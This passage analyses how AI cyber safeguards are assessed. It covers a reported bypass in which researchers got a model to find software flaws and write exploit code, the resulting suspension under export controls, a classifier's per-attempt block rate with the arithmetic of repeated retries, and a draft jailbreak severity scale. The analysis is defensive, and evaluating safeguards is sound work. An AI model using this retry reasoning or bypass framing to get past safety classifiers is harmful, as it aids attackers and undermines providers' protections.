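A rule can also weaken because somebody finds an unauthorised way past it. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

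On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day.

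The suspension also shows a risk of exemptions that depend on a fact about the user, such as nationality. If the provider can't check that fact, the rule blocks everyone. A provider that had verified some users beforehand might have been able to keep serving them.

#### How serious it was

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. The company concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin and that the work was routine for defenders.

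Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right test, but Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which makes a serious misstatement less likely. Its account doesn't explain why the government acted, so it gives only one side of the disagreement.

The closest thing to an independent assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary gives no figures and concerns the safeguards in general more than the severity of the Amazon report. The UK AI Security Institute quickly got answers to single questions about hacking, which suggests that "extraordinarily strong" does not mean impossible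 to bypass.

#### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic says the new classifier it worked on with the government blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it. It is also a rate per attempt. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with a probability of

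*1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%*

Anthropic's claim about the lack of detail therefore matters as much as the percentage. A useful test would let attackers retry many times and then measure the most helpful answer they got.

Anthropic gave a percentage for the technique it had blocked but none for the extra false positives in routine coding, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the disruption. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the new classifier prevented little harm while interrupting many programmers' sessions. Its main benefit may have been that the government agreed to let the model return.

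### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July 2026. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

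The rating starts with four questions:

1. **Capability gain:** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have? The top score of 4 is for help that matches or significantly speeds up an expert's work and could have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
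2. **Breadth:** On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack, once the attacker knows it? This covers skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking.
4. **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker learn the technique? A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

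The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include that a single output is dangerous by itself, that the weakness will take a long time to fix, or that combining it with other known jailbreaks makes both worse.

The ban on lowering the result prevents a company from getting a bad score reduced afterwards. But the company can still argue for a zero on capability gain, which ends the scoring however widely the technique has spread. If Anthropic's comparison was correct, the Amazon report would score zero or close to it. Someone other than the model's maker should therefore decide which existing tools to compare the model with.

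The draft was too new in July to show whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak the same level. A simple check would be to have several teams score the same 20 past cases and compare the results before anyone uses the scale to decide whether to suspend a model.

### Rating a misused exemption

Anthropic wrote the scale for jailbreaks. The table below applies it to exemptions, which is the author's own idea.

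| Question on the scale | Version for a misused exemption | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What did the exemption provide that the user couldn't have got with normal safeguards or other tools? | Well |
| Breadth | How many kinds of harmful work did the exemption allow? | Well, and the provider can answer it before any misuse happens |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill with language models did the user need? | Badly, because exempt users can simply ask |
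| Discoverability | How many other people could get the same access? | Only after this change of wording |

In one hypothetical case, an employee of a small testing firm uses the firm's exemption to break into a company that never agreed to a test. In another, a thief offers the firm's API key for sale, but nobody has used it yet. Both cases involve the same exemption, so capability gain, breadth and ease are the same. Discoverability is higher for the stolen key because anyone can buy it, so the scale would rate the theft at least as high as the break-in.

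That is a sensible way to measure what might happen next, but none of the four questions covers harm that has already occurred, such as the break-in suffered by the employee's victim. A jailbreak report often describes what an attacker could do, whereas a provider investigating a misused exemption may have victims to identify and warn. The provider should therefore record the actual harm separately, along with how long the misuse lasted before anyone noticed.

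The two problems also need different repairs. To close a jailbreak, the provider may have to retrain a classifier for everyone, and legitimate users may get more false positives, as programmers did in July. To stop a misused exemption, the provider can often withdraw one account's access without affecting other users. But if the application check was at fault, the provider also has to find the other people it wrongly approved.
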